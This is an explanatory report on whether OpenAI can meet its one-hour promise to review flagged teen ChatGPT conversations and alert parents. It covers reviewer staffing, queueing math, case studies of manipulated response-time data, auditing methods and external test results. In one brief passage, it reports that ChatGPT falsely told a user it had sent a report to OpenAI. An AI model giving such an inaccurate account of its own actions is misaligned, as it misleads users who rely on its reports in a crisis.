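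The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on the time spent per case. At two minutes each, about 110 people a day would be enough. At 15 minutes, which might allow time to read earlier conversations, the company would need more than 800. At Cigna's 1.2 seconds, one person could clear all 20,000 flags in less than seven hours. A company's claim to have enough staff is therefore hard to assess without knowing what its reviewers do with each case.

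Some flags also need a reviewer who knows a particular language or culture. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Engadget that American teenagers talk about distress differently from teenagers in the Netherlands or Singapore, and that OpenAI would probably need a "substantially global" workforce to respond well within an hour. Splitting reviewers into small language teams is less efficient than having one large team. If 400 of the 20,000 flags are in Dutch, reading them takes about 33 hours a day, which is enough work for fewer than six people. But that small team has to cover all 24 hours, and a few flags arriving together at 3 a.m. can occupy the only Dutch reviewer on duty while English-language reviewers are idle.

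### Queues, nights and weekends

A simple formula connects the size of a queue to the time that cases spend in it. John Little, an operations researcher, proved it in 1961, and it is known as Little's law:

cases waiting = arrival rate × average wait

At 20,000 flags a day, about 833 arrive every hour. If flags wait an hour on average, the queue will average about 833 flags, and if they wait a day, it will average 20,000.

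This gives an auditor a simple way to check a company's figures without opening any conversations. If the company says its average wait is 30 minutes, the queue should contain about 417 flags on average. If the auditor counts the queue at random times over several weeks and typically finds 5,000, the real average wait is about six hours. The formula works for almost any queue, regardless of the order in which staff take cases, as long as the queue isn't growing indefinitely. The auditor also has to count the same kinds of cases throughout. If the company moves old flags to a separate list marked "deprioritized" and the auditor counts only the main queue, the backlog will look smaller than it is.

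Little's law gives only averages, and a company can badly miss a promise to respond within an hour even when its average looks fine. Suppose the company's reviewers can handle 900 flags an hour around the clock, or 21,600 a day, which is more than the 20,000 that arrive. But teenagers don't spread their conversations evenly over the day. Suppose 1,500 flags an hour arrive between 8 p.m. and midnight, and 700 an hour the rest of the time.

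During the evening, the queue grows by 600 flags an hour and reaches 2,400 at midnight. After that it shrinks by only 200 an hour, so the reviewers don't catch up until noon. If they take the oldest flags first, every flag that arrives between 9:30 p.m. and 7:30 a.m. waits more than an hour before anyone opens it. Those 9,000 flags are 45% of the day's total. The average wait for the day is 58 minutes.

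Reduced staffing on weekends can cause a more lasting backlog. If the company halves its staff on Saturdays and Sundays, the reviewers fall behind by 9,200 flags on each of those days and can make up only 1,600 on each weekday. Clearing one weekend's backlog would take more than 11 weekdays, but the next weekend comes after five. The queue would keep growing until the company hired more people, spent less time on each case, or stopped reviewing some flags.

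Sorting the queue by urgency would help a company keep a promise about its most serious cases. A flag about a suicide attempt in progress, for example, could go straight to a reviewer even at midnight. But when all cases take about the same time to review, moving one forward makes others wait longer and the average stays the same, so sorting wouldn't help the company meet a promised average for all flags. The better solution is to schedule more reviewers for the evening, when the flags arrive, though this costs money and requires people to read distressing material at night.

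### What OpenAI's user numbers can and can't show

The closest thing to a published count of flags is the estimate in OpenAI's October 2025 post that, in a given week, about 0.15% of active users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in early 2026. If the share stayed the same, a billion weekly users would mean 1.5 million such people a week.

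Putting these numbers into the staffing formula gives an estimate that could be too high or too low. If each of the 1.2 million people set off one flag a week and each flag took five minutes to review, OpenAI would need nearly 2,400 reviewers at work every day.

Far fewer flags could need quick review. Most of ChatGPT's users are adults, and the promise to parents covers only teenagers with linked accounts. If an adult hasn't named a trusted contact, OpenAI has nobody to alert through that feature and may not send the conversation to a reviewer. The company could also set its classifier to flag only the most explicit messages.

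It could also be much higher, because the estimate leaves out violence and eating disorders, and one user can set off several flags. The largest uncertainty is the number of false alarms. By OpenAI's estimate, about 1,500 in a million users show signs of suicidal planning. A classifier that caught 90% of them would flag 1,350, and if it also wrongly flagged 1% of everybody else, that would add 9,985. Reviewers would face over 11,000 flagged users, about seven and a half times the number who show those signs, and nearly nine in ten of the flags would be false alarms. The 90% and the 1% are invented, but false alarms are a problem for any system that searches for something rare.

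OpenAI warned that because these conversations are so rare, small changes in how it measures them could considerably change its estimate. The estimate still shows that many people may be in danger. It doesn't show how many flags are waiting for review on a Saturday night, and neither would the moderator headcounts that EU law requires the largest platforms to publish.

### Does OpenAI have enough reviewers?

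When reports first emerged of ChatGPT users losing touch with reality, OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. It was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. By the end of September 2025, OpenAI was promising parents that trained people would review such cases.

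*Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, from the Pulitzer Center, an American nonprofit that supports journalism, is the most direct challenge to OpenAI's account. The article describes "a tiny group" searching through millions of ChatGPT messages that "cannot keep up" with the disturbing content. It opens with Sarah, who had felt she was reading other people's diaries. If the team is as overloaded as the article says, Sarah and her colleagues would have had to leave some flags unread, rush through others or reach them too late.

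Lauren Jonas, by contrast, told CNN that OpenAI had enough staff to keep its promise. Josh Golin of Fairplay told Engadget it was "really hard to imagine" that OpenAI had hired enough people to review every troubling chat thoroughly.

The two accounts could both be accurate if they concern different work. A small team might have been unable to get through millions of messages about every kind of danger, while another team handled alerts from linked teenage accounts on time. OpenAI may also have hired more people. But Jonas said that employees review all flagged content, and if that includes the messages in the Pulitzer Center's article, the two accounts conflict. Reporters who speak to former reviewers have some advantage over a company spokesperson, who has an obvious interest in reassuring parents, but a former reviewer may know about only one team at one time. OpenAI could settle much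 of this by publishing how many reviewers work each shift and how long the queue is, including at night.

### When people review a case and still disagree

A company with enough time and reviewers may still make a decision that others don't accept. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Eight people died and at least 25 were wounded, according to The Decoder. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier.

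The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that OpenAI's automated system had flagged the account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some wanted to tell the Canadian police. The company decided not to. It said the conversations had not met its threshold for a referral, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after it learned of the attack.

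Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon, called the failure to report "very disturbing" and summoned OpenAI's safety staff to Ottawa, according to Gadget Review's *Did OpenAI Staff Know About Mass Shooter’s Plans?*. Victims' families have since filed seven lawsuits, Particle News reports, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologized publicly. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knew an attack was being planned and made a "conscious decision not to warn authorities" (Mother Jones, 2026). OpenAI says its staff saw troubling conversations but no imminent plan, and a court may have to decide which account is right.

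According to the reports, several people looked at the account, argued about it and banned the user, so the review was not a rubber stamp. A table of review statistics would list the case as a flag that OpenAI reviewed and acted on. The employees who wanted to call the police seem to have lacked the authority to do so themselves, which the table wouldn't show.

The outcome also depended on the rule the staff were applying. OpenAI changed its referral criteria after the shooting and told the Canadian government that it would have reported the account to the police under the new ones. An auditor judging OpenAI's decisions from 2025 would therefore need the criteria in force at the time and a record of who disagreed and why.

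## Where have self-reported response times proved wrong?

If OpenAI publishes response times, it will calculate them from its own logs. Several public services and one phone network have also reported their speed from their own records, and investigators later found the figures badly wrong. Technology companies have given regulators wrong safety data too, but the older public service and phone cases are more informative about response times because investigators could examine the original records and question the staff who kept them.

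### Veterans' hospitals in Phoenix

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans. In 2013 it wanted patients to get an appointment within 14 days. Hospitals reported their own waiting times, and in Phoenix, Arizona, those times helped determine managers' awards and pay rises.

The Department of Veterans Affairs Office of Inspector General's interim report, *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014), checked a random sample of 226 new patients in the Phoenix system. Official data showed that they waited an average of 24 days for their first primary care appointment and that 43% waited more than 14 days. The inspectors found that the average was 115 days and that 84% waited more than 14 days. At least a quarter of the patients had received some other care in the Phoenix system, for example in the emergency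 department.

Most of the difference came from counting the wait from when staff created an appointment instead of from when the veteran requested one.

Some veterans' waits weren't being measured at all. In April 2014 the official waiting list had about 1,400 names, but the inspectors found another 1,700 veterans who wanted a primary care appointment and weren't on it. About 400 of them had phoned a helpline, and the only record of their requests was screenshots that staff were supposed to copy onto the list. Employees said they destroyed printouts of earlier screenshots after dealing with them, so the inspectors couldn't confirm that those earlier callers ever got an appointment. By August the inspectors had found more than 3,500 veterans missing from the list, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's final report, *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling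 Practices* (2014).

Schedulers typed in the date an existing patient wanted to be seen, and the patient's wait was counted from that date. Some schedulers looked up the next free appointment and entered its date as the one the patient wanted, so the recorded wait was zero days. Phoenix recorded a wait of zero days for 66% of existing patients' primary care appointments. The inspectors interviewed 79 employees about scheduling, and 30 said they had entered the wrong date. Eleven said they had "fixed" waits of more than 14 days or been instructed to.

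Two Phoenix doctors, Samuel Foote and Katherine Mitchell, were the main complainants. The watchdog had already published 18 reports on scheduling since 2005, and a senior VA official had described many of the same tricks in a 2010 memo. The VA had disputed the watchdog's findings in 2007, arguing that patients' preferences explained the differences. In Phoenix, some of the controls that log changes to the scheduling system were switched off, which made it harder to tell whether anyone had maliciously altered the data.

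A whistleblower alleged that 40 veterans had died while waiting. The inspectors reviewed the records of 3,409 patients and found 28 with clinically significant delays, six of whom had died. They could not conclude that the delays had caused the deaths.

The watchdog opened investigations at 93 Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) sites and found that manipulation of waiting times was common throughout the system. The VA removed the 14-day goal from employees' performance contracts and turned on the change logs at all its medical facilities. In *VA Outlines Actions Taken to Improve Access to Care* (2014), it accepted the watchdog's 24 recommendations and apologized to veterans.

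### English ambulances and the eight-minute target

From 2001, ambulance services in England were supposed to reach 75% of the most urgent (category A) calls within eight minutes. Each local service, or trust, recorded its own times. Between 2002 and 2005, the government rated every trust from zero to three stars, based heavily on this target. It publicly named the trusts with no stars as failing, and their chief executives could lose their jobs.

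Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, report that the Commission for Health Improvement, the inspectorate at the time, found during a routine review that one service had "corrected" times of more than eight minutes to less than eight. The Commission then reanalyzed the data from every ambulance service in England and found such corrections in about a third of trusts. Hamblin had worked on the analysis at the Commission.

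Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, plot the response times of two services. In one, the number of calls falls gradually with each extra second after the peak, with no spike at eight minutes, as expected when a service records its times honestly. The other has a tall spike at eight minutes, which strongly implies that someone had changed times that were between eight and nine minutes.

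Trusts could also improve their figures without changing a recorded time. Each trust decided which calls were immediately life-threatening (category A), and the share ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Staff at many trusts alleged that control rooms used this freedom to downgrade calls they expected to reach late or had already reached late. The Commission found hard evidence of this in only one place. Staff also alleged that some trusts moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people within eight minutes. This would improve a trust's figures but give rural patients a worse service.

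The practice continued after the Commission's report. In 2006, after whistleblowers at one trust contacted the health service's fraud investigators, an audit found that six of the 31 trusts had recorded response times inaccurately. Some had started the clock late, and some had changed a call's urgency afterwards to fit the response time. In Wiltshire, which the Commission had identified as one of the worst offenders, control room staff changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. The service had changed its leadership at least twice since the Commission's report.

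A government review in 2005 recommended starting the clock when the call connects, which left less room for interpretation. The current NHS rules take a similar approach, allowing at most 30 seconds before the clock starts for the most urgent calls.

### How Openreach moved its deadlines

Openreach, a division of the British telecoms group BT, installs high-speed business lines that other phone and internet companies rent. It had promised to install each line within 30 working days, and it owed the customer a month's rental for every day it was late, up to 60 days.

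The contract let Openreach extend deadlines in some cases. If it couldn't get into a building, for example, it could assume that the customer agreed to a later date, which the contract called "deemed consent". It had to tell the customer as soon as reasonably practicable. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, found in its *Confirmation Decision under Section 96C of the Communications Act 2003* (2017) that Openreach had systematically used these extensions after the deadline had passed in order to pay less compensation.

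Openreach even extended deadlines after the work was finished. From April 2013, a special team searched the history of completed orders for delays that could have justified an extension at the time. Ofcom gives a hypothetical example of a line that Openreach finishes ten working days late in August. The team finds a five-day problem with site access in March for which nobody had claimed an extension. Openreach then pays compensation for five days instead of ten and doesn't tell the customer why.

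Internal documents called this "date management". In June 2013, 828 unfinished orders were past their due dates, and a presentation made it a priority to bring that number below 200 in five weeks. Staff could do this by completing the orders or by "date managing" them. A 2014 plan aimed to raise the share of orders delivered on time from 79% to 95%. The plan included real improvements, but moving the due dates of 16 late orders for every 100 orders overall would have raised the figure just as much.

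The practice came to light because the customers were large companies that tracked their orders. Vodafone complained to Ofcom in 2015, and what Ofcom found while handling the complaint led it to open a wider investigation. It took a sample from more than 8,600 orders completed between May and July 2014 and found that Openreach had failed to give proper notice of about 19% of the extensions.

Ofcom concluded that senior managers acted deliberately, though it found no evidence that Openreach's top executives set out to break the rules. BT accepted liability, and Ofcom reduced its fine from £60 million to £42 million. According to Silicon UK's *Ofcom Fines BT £42m For Breaching Ethernet Contract Commitments*, BT set aside a further £300 million to compensate customers.

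### Nursing homes and their payrolls

American nursing homes used to report their own staffing levels to the federal government, which used the figures in its public star ratings. The reports covered only two weeks around the time of a home's annual inspection, and officials rarely checked them. In 2018 the government began basing the staffing ratings on daily payroll records instead.

Kaiser Health News, a US health news service, compared the two sets of figures that year. Seven in ten homes had lower staffing under the new method, and the average fell by 12%. Homes had 11% fewer nurses on duty at weekends than on weekdays, which a two-week average would have hidden. Some homes may have reported their two weeks honestly and still overstated their usual staffing, because they often had more staff in those weeks. *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations*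 (Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski, 2019) found from the payroll data that staffing rose around inspections and fell again afterwards.

These figures measure staffing rather than speed, but they are relevant to Lauren Jonas's statement that OpenAI has enough people to keep its promise. Payroll and shift records would show how many reviewers were working on a given Saturday night. They are harder to fake than a figure written for a report because the company uses them to pay wages.

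### The same methods in a queue of flagged conversations

There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic has manipulated its response times. But staff handling a queue of flags could use any of the methods from these cases.

| Method | Example | What it could look like in a queue of flags |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the clock late | Phoenix started counting when staff created an appointment | Flags wait in a holding area, and the hour starts when software releases them to reviewers |
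| Pausing or extending it | Openreach moved due dates that had already passed | Staff mark a late case as "waiting for a specialist" and subtract that time |
| Reclassifying hard cases | Some ambulance trusts changed a call's urgency after the event | A late self-harm case becomes a "general wellbeing" case, which has no time limit |
| Leaving cases off the list | Phoenix had more than 3,500 veterans waiting outside its official list | The company leaves "deprioritized" flags out of its figures |
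| Closing cases without doing the work | One VA facility deleted referrals more than 90 days old without adequate review | Staff close a weekend's backlog in bulk, and the log counts each flag as reviewed |
| Editing times | Wiltshire control room staff changed recorded response times | Someone changes a decision time from 63 minutes to 59 |

Only the last of these requires anyone to enter a false time, and the others can start from a sensible rule. It's reasonable to pause the clock on a case while a clinician reviews it if the published figure measures only the reviewers' own work, but a parent expecting an alert still waits the whole time. Closing duplicate flags in bulk is also reasonable, but Cigna's doctors showed how easily staff can sign off cases that way without reading them.

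An organization can also perform well only while it is being measured. English hospitals had a target of treating emergency patients within four hours, and according to surveys by the British Medical Association, many brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the measurement period. An AI company could similarly move reviewers from other work into the queue for parents' alerts during an audit. The recorded response times would be accurate, but they would be a poor guide to the rest of the year.

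Work that a target doesn't cover can also suffer. Bevan and Hood describe an English hospital that met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. If OpenAI's one-hour promise applies only to linked teenage accounts, the company could keep it and publish excellent figures by taking reviewers away from flags on adults' accounts.

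In Phoenix, managers' pay depended partly on the figures. Chief executives of ambulance trusts could lose their jobs, and Openreach owed compensation for each late day. OpenAI has less reason to falsify a response time today because it publishes none and faces no fixed penalty for a late alert. That would change if a regulator fined it for missing the one-hour target, or if managers' bonuses depended on meeting it.

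### How to find distortion in the data

An auditor can start by counting how many cases finish just before and just after the limit. In this invented example, a company handles 10,000 flags in a month and reports that it decided 91% of them within an hour, just above its target of 90%. Between 45 and 70 minutes, the records look like this:

| Minutes from prompt to decision | Cases expected from the trend | Cases recorded |
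|---|---|---|
| 45–50 | 360 | 360 |
| 50–55 | 320 | 320 |
| 55–60 | 280 | 480 |
| 60–65 | 240 | 40 |
| 65–70 | 200 | 200 |

The number of cases should fall by about 40 with each band. Instead, there are 200 more than expected just before the limit and 200 fewer just after it, which suggests that someone changed the records of about 200 cases, or 2% of the total, to put them within the limit. Without those changes, the company would have met the limit in 8,900 cases, or 89%, and missed its target.

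The Commission for Health Improvement used a similar test on the ambulance data. It fitted a trend line to the calls that took between seven and eight minutes, used the line to predict how many should have taken between eight and nine, and compared that prediction with the recorded number. For trusts that it judged to have a significant break at eight minutes, the recorded number was usually outside the prediction's margin for chance. An auditor who wants to estimate how many cases staff moved should fit the line to times further from the limit, because the moved cases inflate the counts in the last few minutes before it.

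A spike can have causes other than cheating. At one ambulance service, the times bunched at every whole minute because staff entered many of them by hand and rounded. Reviewers may also hurry to finish cases that are about to go over the hour, which would produce a spike before the limit and a gap after it without any false entries. To tell the difference, an auditor would need to know when each time was entered and whether anyone changed it later. If someone edited the decision times of the 200 extra cases the next morning, it's hard to think of an innocent explanation. If nobody edited them but reviewers spent 30 seconds on each case, the times are accurate, but the reviews may have been too hasty.

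Other methods leave different evidence. In Phoenix, the records showed a wait of zero for two-thirds of existing patients, which is suspicious because it's unlikely that so many could be seen on exactly the day they wanted. At Openreach, an auditor could have looked for due dates that were changed after they had passed. One manager noted in an internal email that two orders from 2012 had between 13 and 22 date changes each.

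An auditor can't detect cases that were never on the list by studying the recorded times. The auditor needs a second record that someone else created for another purpose. The Phoenix VA had a separate report of newly enrolled veterans who had asked for an appointment. It listed 1,138 people, with an average wait of 200 days, and only 53 of them were on the official waiting list. For an AI company, the nearest equivalent is the classifier's raw output. If the classifier raised 20,000 flags in a day and only 17,000 reached the review queue, the company would have to explain what happened to the other 3,000.

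The people who wait can also provide a second record of response times. In 2004–05, English hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they did. The survey doesn't prove that the official figure was false, because patients may misremember or count from a different moment. Still, a gap of 19 percentage points justifies checking the hospitals' records. Parents could report when an alert arrived, but most would not know when their child sent the message that triggered it, so they usually couldn't tell how long the alert took.

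Many of the errors an auditor finds will be honest ones. In 2002 the UK's Audit Commission spot-checked waiting-time data at 41 English hospital trusts. It found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

### Did the targets improve anything?

The ambulance target seems to have led to faster ambulances as well as false records. In the year before star ratings, three English trusts reached 75% of category A calls within eight minutes. By 2004–05, 26 of 31 did. The Commission estimated that corrections improved a trust's result by at most 6%, while results had risen by up to 20% since 1999. The corrections can't explain the whole improvement, though this estimate doesn't cover trusts that changed which calls they counted as urgent.

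Wales had the same target as England for the same year but no star ratings. Scotland and Northern Ireland adopted the target later, also without ratings. England met it on average from 2003, while services in the other three countries reached fewer than 60% of category A calls in time. Wales responded by lowering its target to 65% and then 60%, and missed those too.

Official figures that Bevan and Hood collected show that in March 2003 almost no patients on English waiting lists had waited more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Bevan and Hamblin cite research showing that differences in overall funding did not explain the gap between the countries.

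Bevan and Hood accept that reported performance improved dramatically, but say nobody knows how much of the improvement was real, because there was no systematic audit of the data. Bevan and Hamblin are more positive about the effect of the ratings, though they strongly criticize the government for ignoring the manipulation. For ambulances, Bevan and Hamblin's case seems stronger, because there is at least an estimate of how much the edited times mattered, and because the figures held up fairly well later. In 2009–10 English services reached 74.3% of category A calls within eight minutes, according to the National Audit Office's *Transforming NHS ambulance services* (2011), even though the clock by then started when the call connected.

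Part of that speed came from waste. The National Audit Office found that services increasingly sent several vehicles to one incident, which led to millions of unnecessary journeys. Trusts also improved mainly where the ratings required it. Less urgent calls had no eight-minute target, and only one trust reached 75% of them within eight minutes throughout the period.

Publishing results seems to matter more than measuring them. Bevan and Hamblin describe an experiment in Wisconsin in which researchers published quality ratings for one group of hospitals, gave a second group its ratings privately, and gave a third group none. The hospitals with public ratings made significantly greater efforts to improve than either of the other groups. Publishing the ratings didn't cause these hospitals to lose or gain patients, and managers of poorly rated hospitals said they acted to protect their hospital's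 reputation. An AI company might react the same way to a published response time, even if few families would change chatbots because of it.

But publication also gives the company a reason to manipulate the figure. Bevan and Hamblin therefore argue that any such system should include checks against manipulation from the start. Inspectors in England had described the editing of ambulance times by 2003, but staff in Wiltshire were still editing them in 2006. By that standard, OpenAI's logs should already keep the original times and a record of every change, because its first Community Safety Report will cover the second half of 2026.

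## What can outsiders learn by posing as users?

Outsiders can't see OpenAI's logs, but almost anyone can open an account. A tester can pose as a teenager, link the account to a second one set up as the parent's, write messages that should cause concern, and wait for an alert. The tester also knows when they sent each message, which a real parent usually wouldn't know.

### Tests of ChatGPT's parental alerts

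Common Sense Media started testing OpenAI's alerts to parents within weeks of their introduction in September 2025. It reported in an October press release that alerts about suicide or self-harm "frequently arrived over 24 hours later" (Common Sense Media, 2025). According to Engadget, the group's tests in November found delays ranging from 24 hours to more than 48, and some alerts never came even though the messages were explicit. A day is a long time if a child is in danger, though OpenAI had not yet set a deadline for alerting parents.

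The organization tested again in 2026, before and after ChatGPT for Teens launched on August 18. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) covers more than 4,000 prompts, many of them about features other than alerts, such as homework help. Testers opened more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history to find out what it takes to trigger an alert, and linked each one to a parent's account before the conversation began. They invented four teenagers aged 13 to 17, with family backgrounds and instructions for how much to reveal as the conversation went on. One talked about suicide, one about self-harm and two about eating disorders.

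The sessions lasted either less than five minutes or 15, 30 or 45 minutes, and two characters also had hour-long sessions. In every session, the tester described the danger explicitly within the first few exchanges. No alert arrived from any of these accounts, within the hour or later. In one test on a linked account, ChatGPT told the supposed 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact her parents, even though alerts were switched on.

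The testers also ran a much longer series of prompts on two linked accounts in the name of 13-year-olds, and these did produce alerts.

| When | Accounts | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| October and November 2025 | Accounts in the first tests | Often 24 to more than 48 hours late, and some never came |
| July 13 to August 17, 2026 | One account, 990 prompts over several weeks | Two, one after three hours and one after three days |
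| August 25 to September 28, 2026 | One account, 450 prompts | Two, each within the hour |
| 2026 | More than a dozen new accounts, sessions of up to an hour | None |

The institute compares this with its tests of AI mental health apps for teenagers, where a parent or guardian got a phone call within 15 minutes of a tester disclosing the same kind of danger. A fast warning is therefore possible, although a specialist app has far fewer conversations to search. The institute accepts that some difference is reasonable because ChatGPT is a larger and more global product.

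### OpenAI's three-hour explanation

OpenAI disputed the results. When it reviewed a draft, it told the institute that parents can't receive alerts until about three hours after the accounts are linked. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes the company as saying "the bulk of their testing" may have finished before parental controls were active.

The testers couldn't have learned about this delay from OpenAI's instructions, because the help page *Parental controls in ChatGPT* didn't mention it at the start of August 2026. OpenAI later added the warning about "up to a few hours", and the institute says OpenAI did so after raising the point with the testers. Families who linked their accounts in August couldn't have known about the delay either.

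*ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson then attributed the delay to checks on the parent's identity, which can take several hours but are often much faster. The spokesperson said "we have committed" to sending alerts in less than an hour once the accounts are linked, which is firmer than the aim Lauren Jonas described in August. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports a similar explanation, that much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking.

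These explanations don't quite match the help page, where the delay comes after linking. If the identity checks hold up the link itself, an account that already shows as linked should be past them, and the institute says it had linked every account before testing. OpenAI also hasn't explained what happens when its classifier raises a flag during the delay. It might send the alert once the link is active, or the parent might never hear about it.

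The institute checked its accounts and found that it had linked some less than three hours before testing and others more than three hours before. It stands by its interpretation. If even a few accounts were past the delay and still produced nothing, OpenAI's explanation doesn't cover every failure. But the institute doesn't say how many such accounts there were, and it matters a lot whether there were two or ten.

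The linking delay might explain the alert that took three hours, if the tester disclosed a crisis as soon as the accounts were linked, but it cannot explain one that took three days.

The institute measured those two delays from the first message that disclosed a crisis, but OpenAI's alerts don't give the time of the conversation that triggered them. If the classifier first flagged a message on the third day, OpenAI may have met its one-hour target even though the parent of a real child would have waited three days.

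### Does an account's history matter?

The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is, because only accounts with a long record of sensitive conversations produced any. It warns that a teenager who has used ChatGPT for months for homework, and then discloses a crisis for the first time, may be no better protected than a user with a new account. This is an inference, since the institute didn't test such an account.

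The suspicion is reasonable, but the two groups of accounts also differed in other ways. The accounts that produced alerts were paid, while the new accounts were free. The new accounts also received different prompts, and they stayed in use long enough that the linking delay could hardly have affected most of the testing. Any of these differences, alone or together, might explain the results.

The dates also suggest that the system responded once the feature existed, rather than needing weeks of evidence. Post-launch testing began on August 25, and the institute's screenshot of the first alert from that period comes from a test on August 28. Unless the testers had used the account earlier, it had no more than four days of history. The second alert, about disordered eating, came from a test on September 11. OpenAI had switched on alerts for eating disorders only the day before, more than three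 weeks after announcing them.

The late start also affects the tests on new accounts. A session about an eating disorder before September 10 could not have produced that kind of alert, however explicit it was. But at least one test on a free account in a 16-year-old's name took place on September 17, so the late start probably doesn't explain every missing alert.

BrightCanary, which sells software for monitoring children's phones, has published two smaller tests. *ChatGPT Safety Notifications* describes a linked teenage account that produced no alerts in January 2026, even though the messages used wording that ChatGPT had said should trigger one. ChatGPT is an unreliable source on what triggers an alert, though, and it falsely told Allan Brooks that it had sent a report to OpenAI. In *How to Use ChatGPT Parental Controls*, a writer posed as a 13-year-old in immediate danger and had received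 no alert more than 48 hours later. These results agree with Common Sense Media's, but BrightCanary gains customers when OpenAI's alerts fail.

ABC News reports that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. Its verdict was harsh, so there is little sign that the funding made it more lenient. It gave OpenAI a draft to check for errors and says OpenAI had no say over the findings.

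The evidence so far suggests that a teenager could be explicit about suicide on a newly linked account without a parent receiving any alert. We don't yet know how often this happens on accounts that real families have used for months. The two alerts that arrived within an hour suggest that the system had become faster since 2025, but they are very weak evidence because both came from one account.

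### What a missing alert can't show

A tester who receives no alert can't tell why, and neither could a parent. The classifier may have missed the conversation, a reviewer may have dismissed the flag or not reached it yet, or the alert may have failed to arrive. In a test, the reviewer may also have noticed that the account didn't belong to a real teenager.

OpenAI may also hold back repeat alerts on purpose. After each of the two alerts that followed the launch, the testers kept raising the same topics, but no further alerts came. A parent who has just received a warning may not need another an hour later, but might well need one the following week.

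These failures need different remedies. Hiring more reviewers won't help if the classifier missed the conversation, and a more sensitive classifier won't help if a reviewer dismissed it. OpenAI could tell from its logs which failure occurred, but the tester knows only that no response arrived.

An alert that does arrive is more informative, because it proves that every step worked at least once and sets an upper limit on how long the steps took together. It doesn't prove that a person read the conversation, since software could send the same email, but a tester could look for indirect signs in the timing. People are probably involved if alerts take much longer at night and on weekends, but probably not if alerts always arrive within seconds, even at 4 a.m.

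The institute asked OpenAI to state in each alert when the conversation took place, and to publish what triggers an alert and how long an alert should take. Real parents could then measure much of the delay without anyone posing as a child.

### Why 990 prompts are not 990 tests

One well-timed alert could be the right response to dozens of messages, so two alerts from 450 prompts can't be read as a success rate of less than half a percent. No sensible system would send a parent 450 alerts in a month. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline number in ChatGPT's reply, but the threshold for that is much lower than for alerting a parent. Some of the prompts also concerned conditions that OpenAI's alerts don't cover.

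Even a perfect set of prompts would reveal very little about how a company handles accounts in general if they all came from one account. All 990 prompts in the earlier series shared an account, a chat history, a link to a parent and an address for alerts. If the link to the parent was faulty, all 990 would fail for the same reason. A reviewer who had once decided that the account was harmless might also dismiss everything that followed.

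Statisticians can express this as an effective sample size, the number of independent tests that would be equally informative:

effective number = prompts / (1 + (prompts per account − 1) × correlation)

The correlation measures how similar the results from one account are. At 0, every prompt is a separate test, and at 1, all prompts give the same result. At 0.5, the 990 prompts would be equivalent to 990 / 495.5, or about two, independent tests. Even at 0.1, they would be equivalent to only about ten. Estimating the correlation requires comparing accounts, so it can't be done with only one.

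Accounts are the sensible unit for measuring the size of a test of a claim about families. The test with more than a dozen new accounts was therefore the larger one, although it involved far less typing.

### How many tests would be enough?

Suppose alerts fail at a rate p, and the tests are independent. The chance that n tests in a row all succeed is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance at 5%:

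(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, p, is close to 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is about 15% after 20 tests without a failure and about 3% after 100, but no number of clean tests can show that the rate is zero.

The same formula gives the number of accounts testers need. If 5% of alerts fail, 59 independent tests give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If 1% fail, the same chance requires 299 tests. A tester with a dozen accounts would therefore be unlikely to detect a 1% failure rate.

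Large failures are much easier to find than small ones because even a small sample can reveal them. In covert tests of US airport security that became public in 2015, inspectors carried mock weapons or explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

None of the institute's new accounts produced an alert, so here the formula gives an upper limit on the success rate instead. If the 12 accounts were independent, the true share producing alerts could have been as high as 22%. If only six were past OpenAI's three-hour delay, it could have been as high as 39%. Either rate would be alarmingly low for a safety feature. But the accounts shared four characters and one group of testers, so they weren't fully independent, and the real uncertainty is greater.

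Demanding a perfect score would be unfair to the company. A service that handled 97% of cases on time would have only a 17% chance of passing all 59 tests. Publishing the failure rate with its margin of error is more informative. If 30 of 300 independent tests produced a late alert or none, the estimated failure rate would be 10%, and the true rate would probably lie between 7% and 14%.

### Hate-speech notices in the EU

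The closest precedent for testing response times from outside is the EU's monitoring of illegal hate speech. In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed with the European Commission to review most valid notices within 24 hours. To check, civil society groups across the EU reported posts they considered illegal, usually over about six weeks, and recorded what the companies did. The Commission then published the share of notices the companies assessed within 24 hours.

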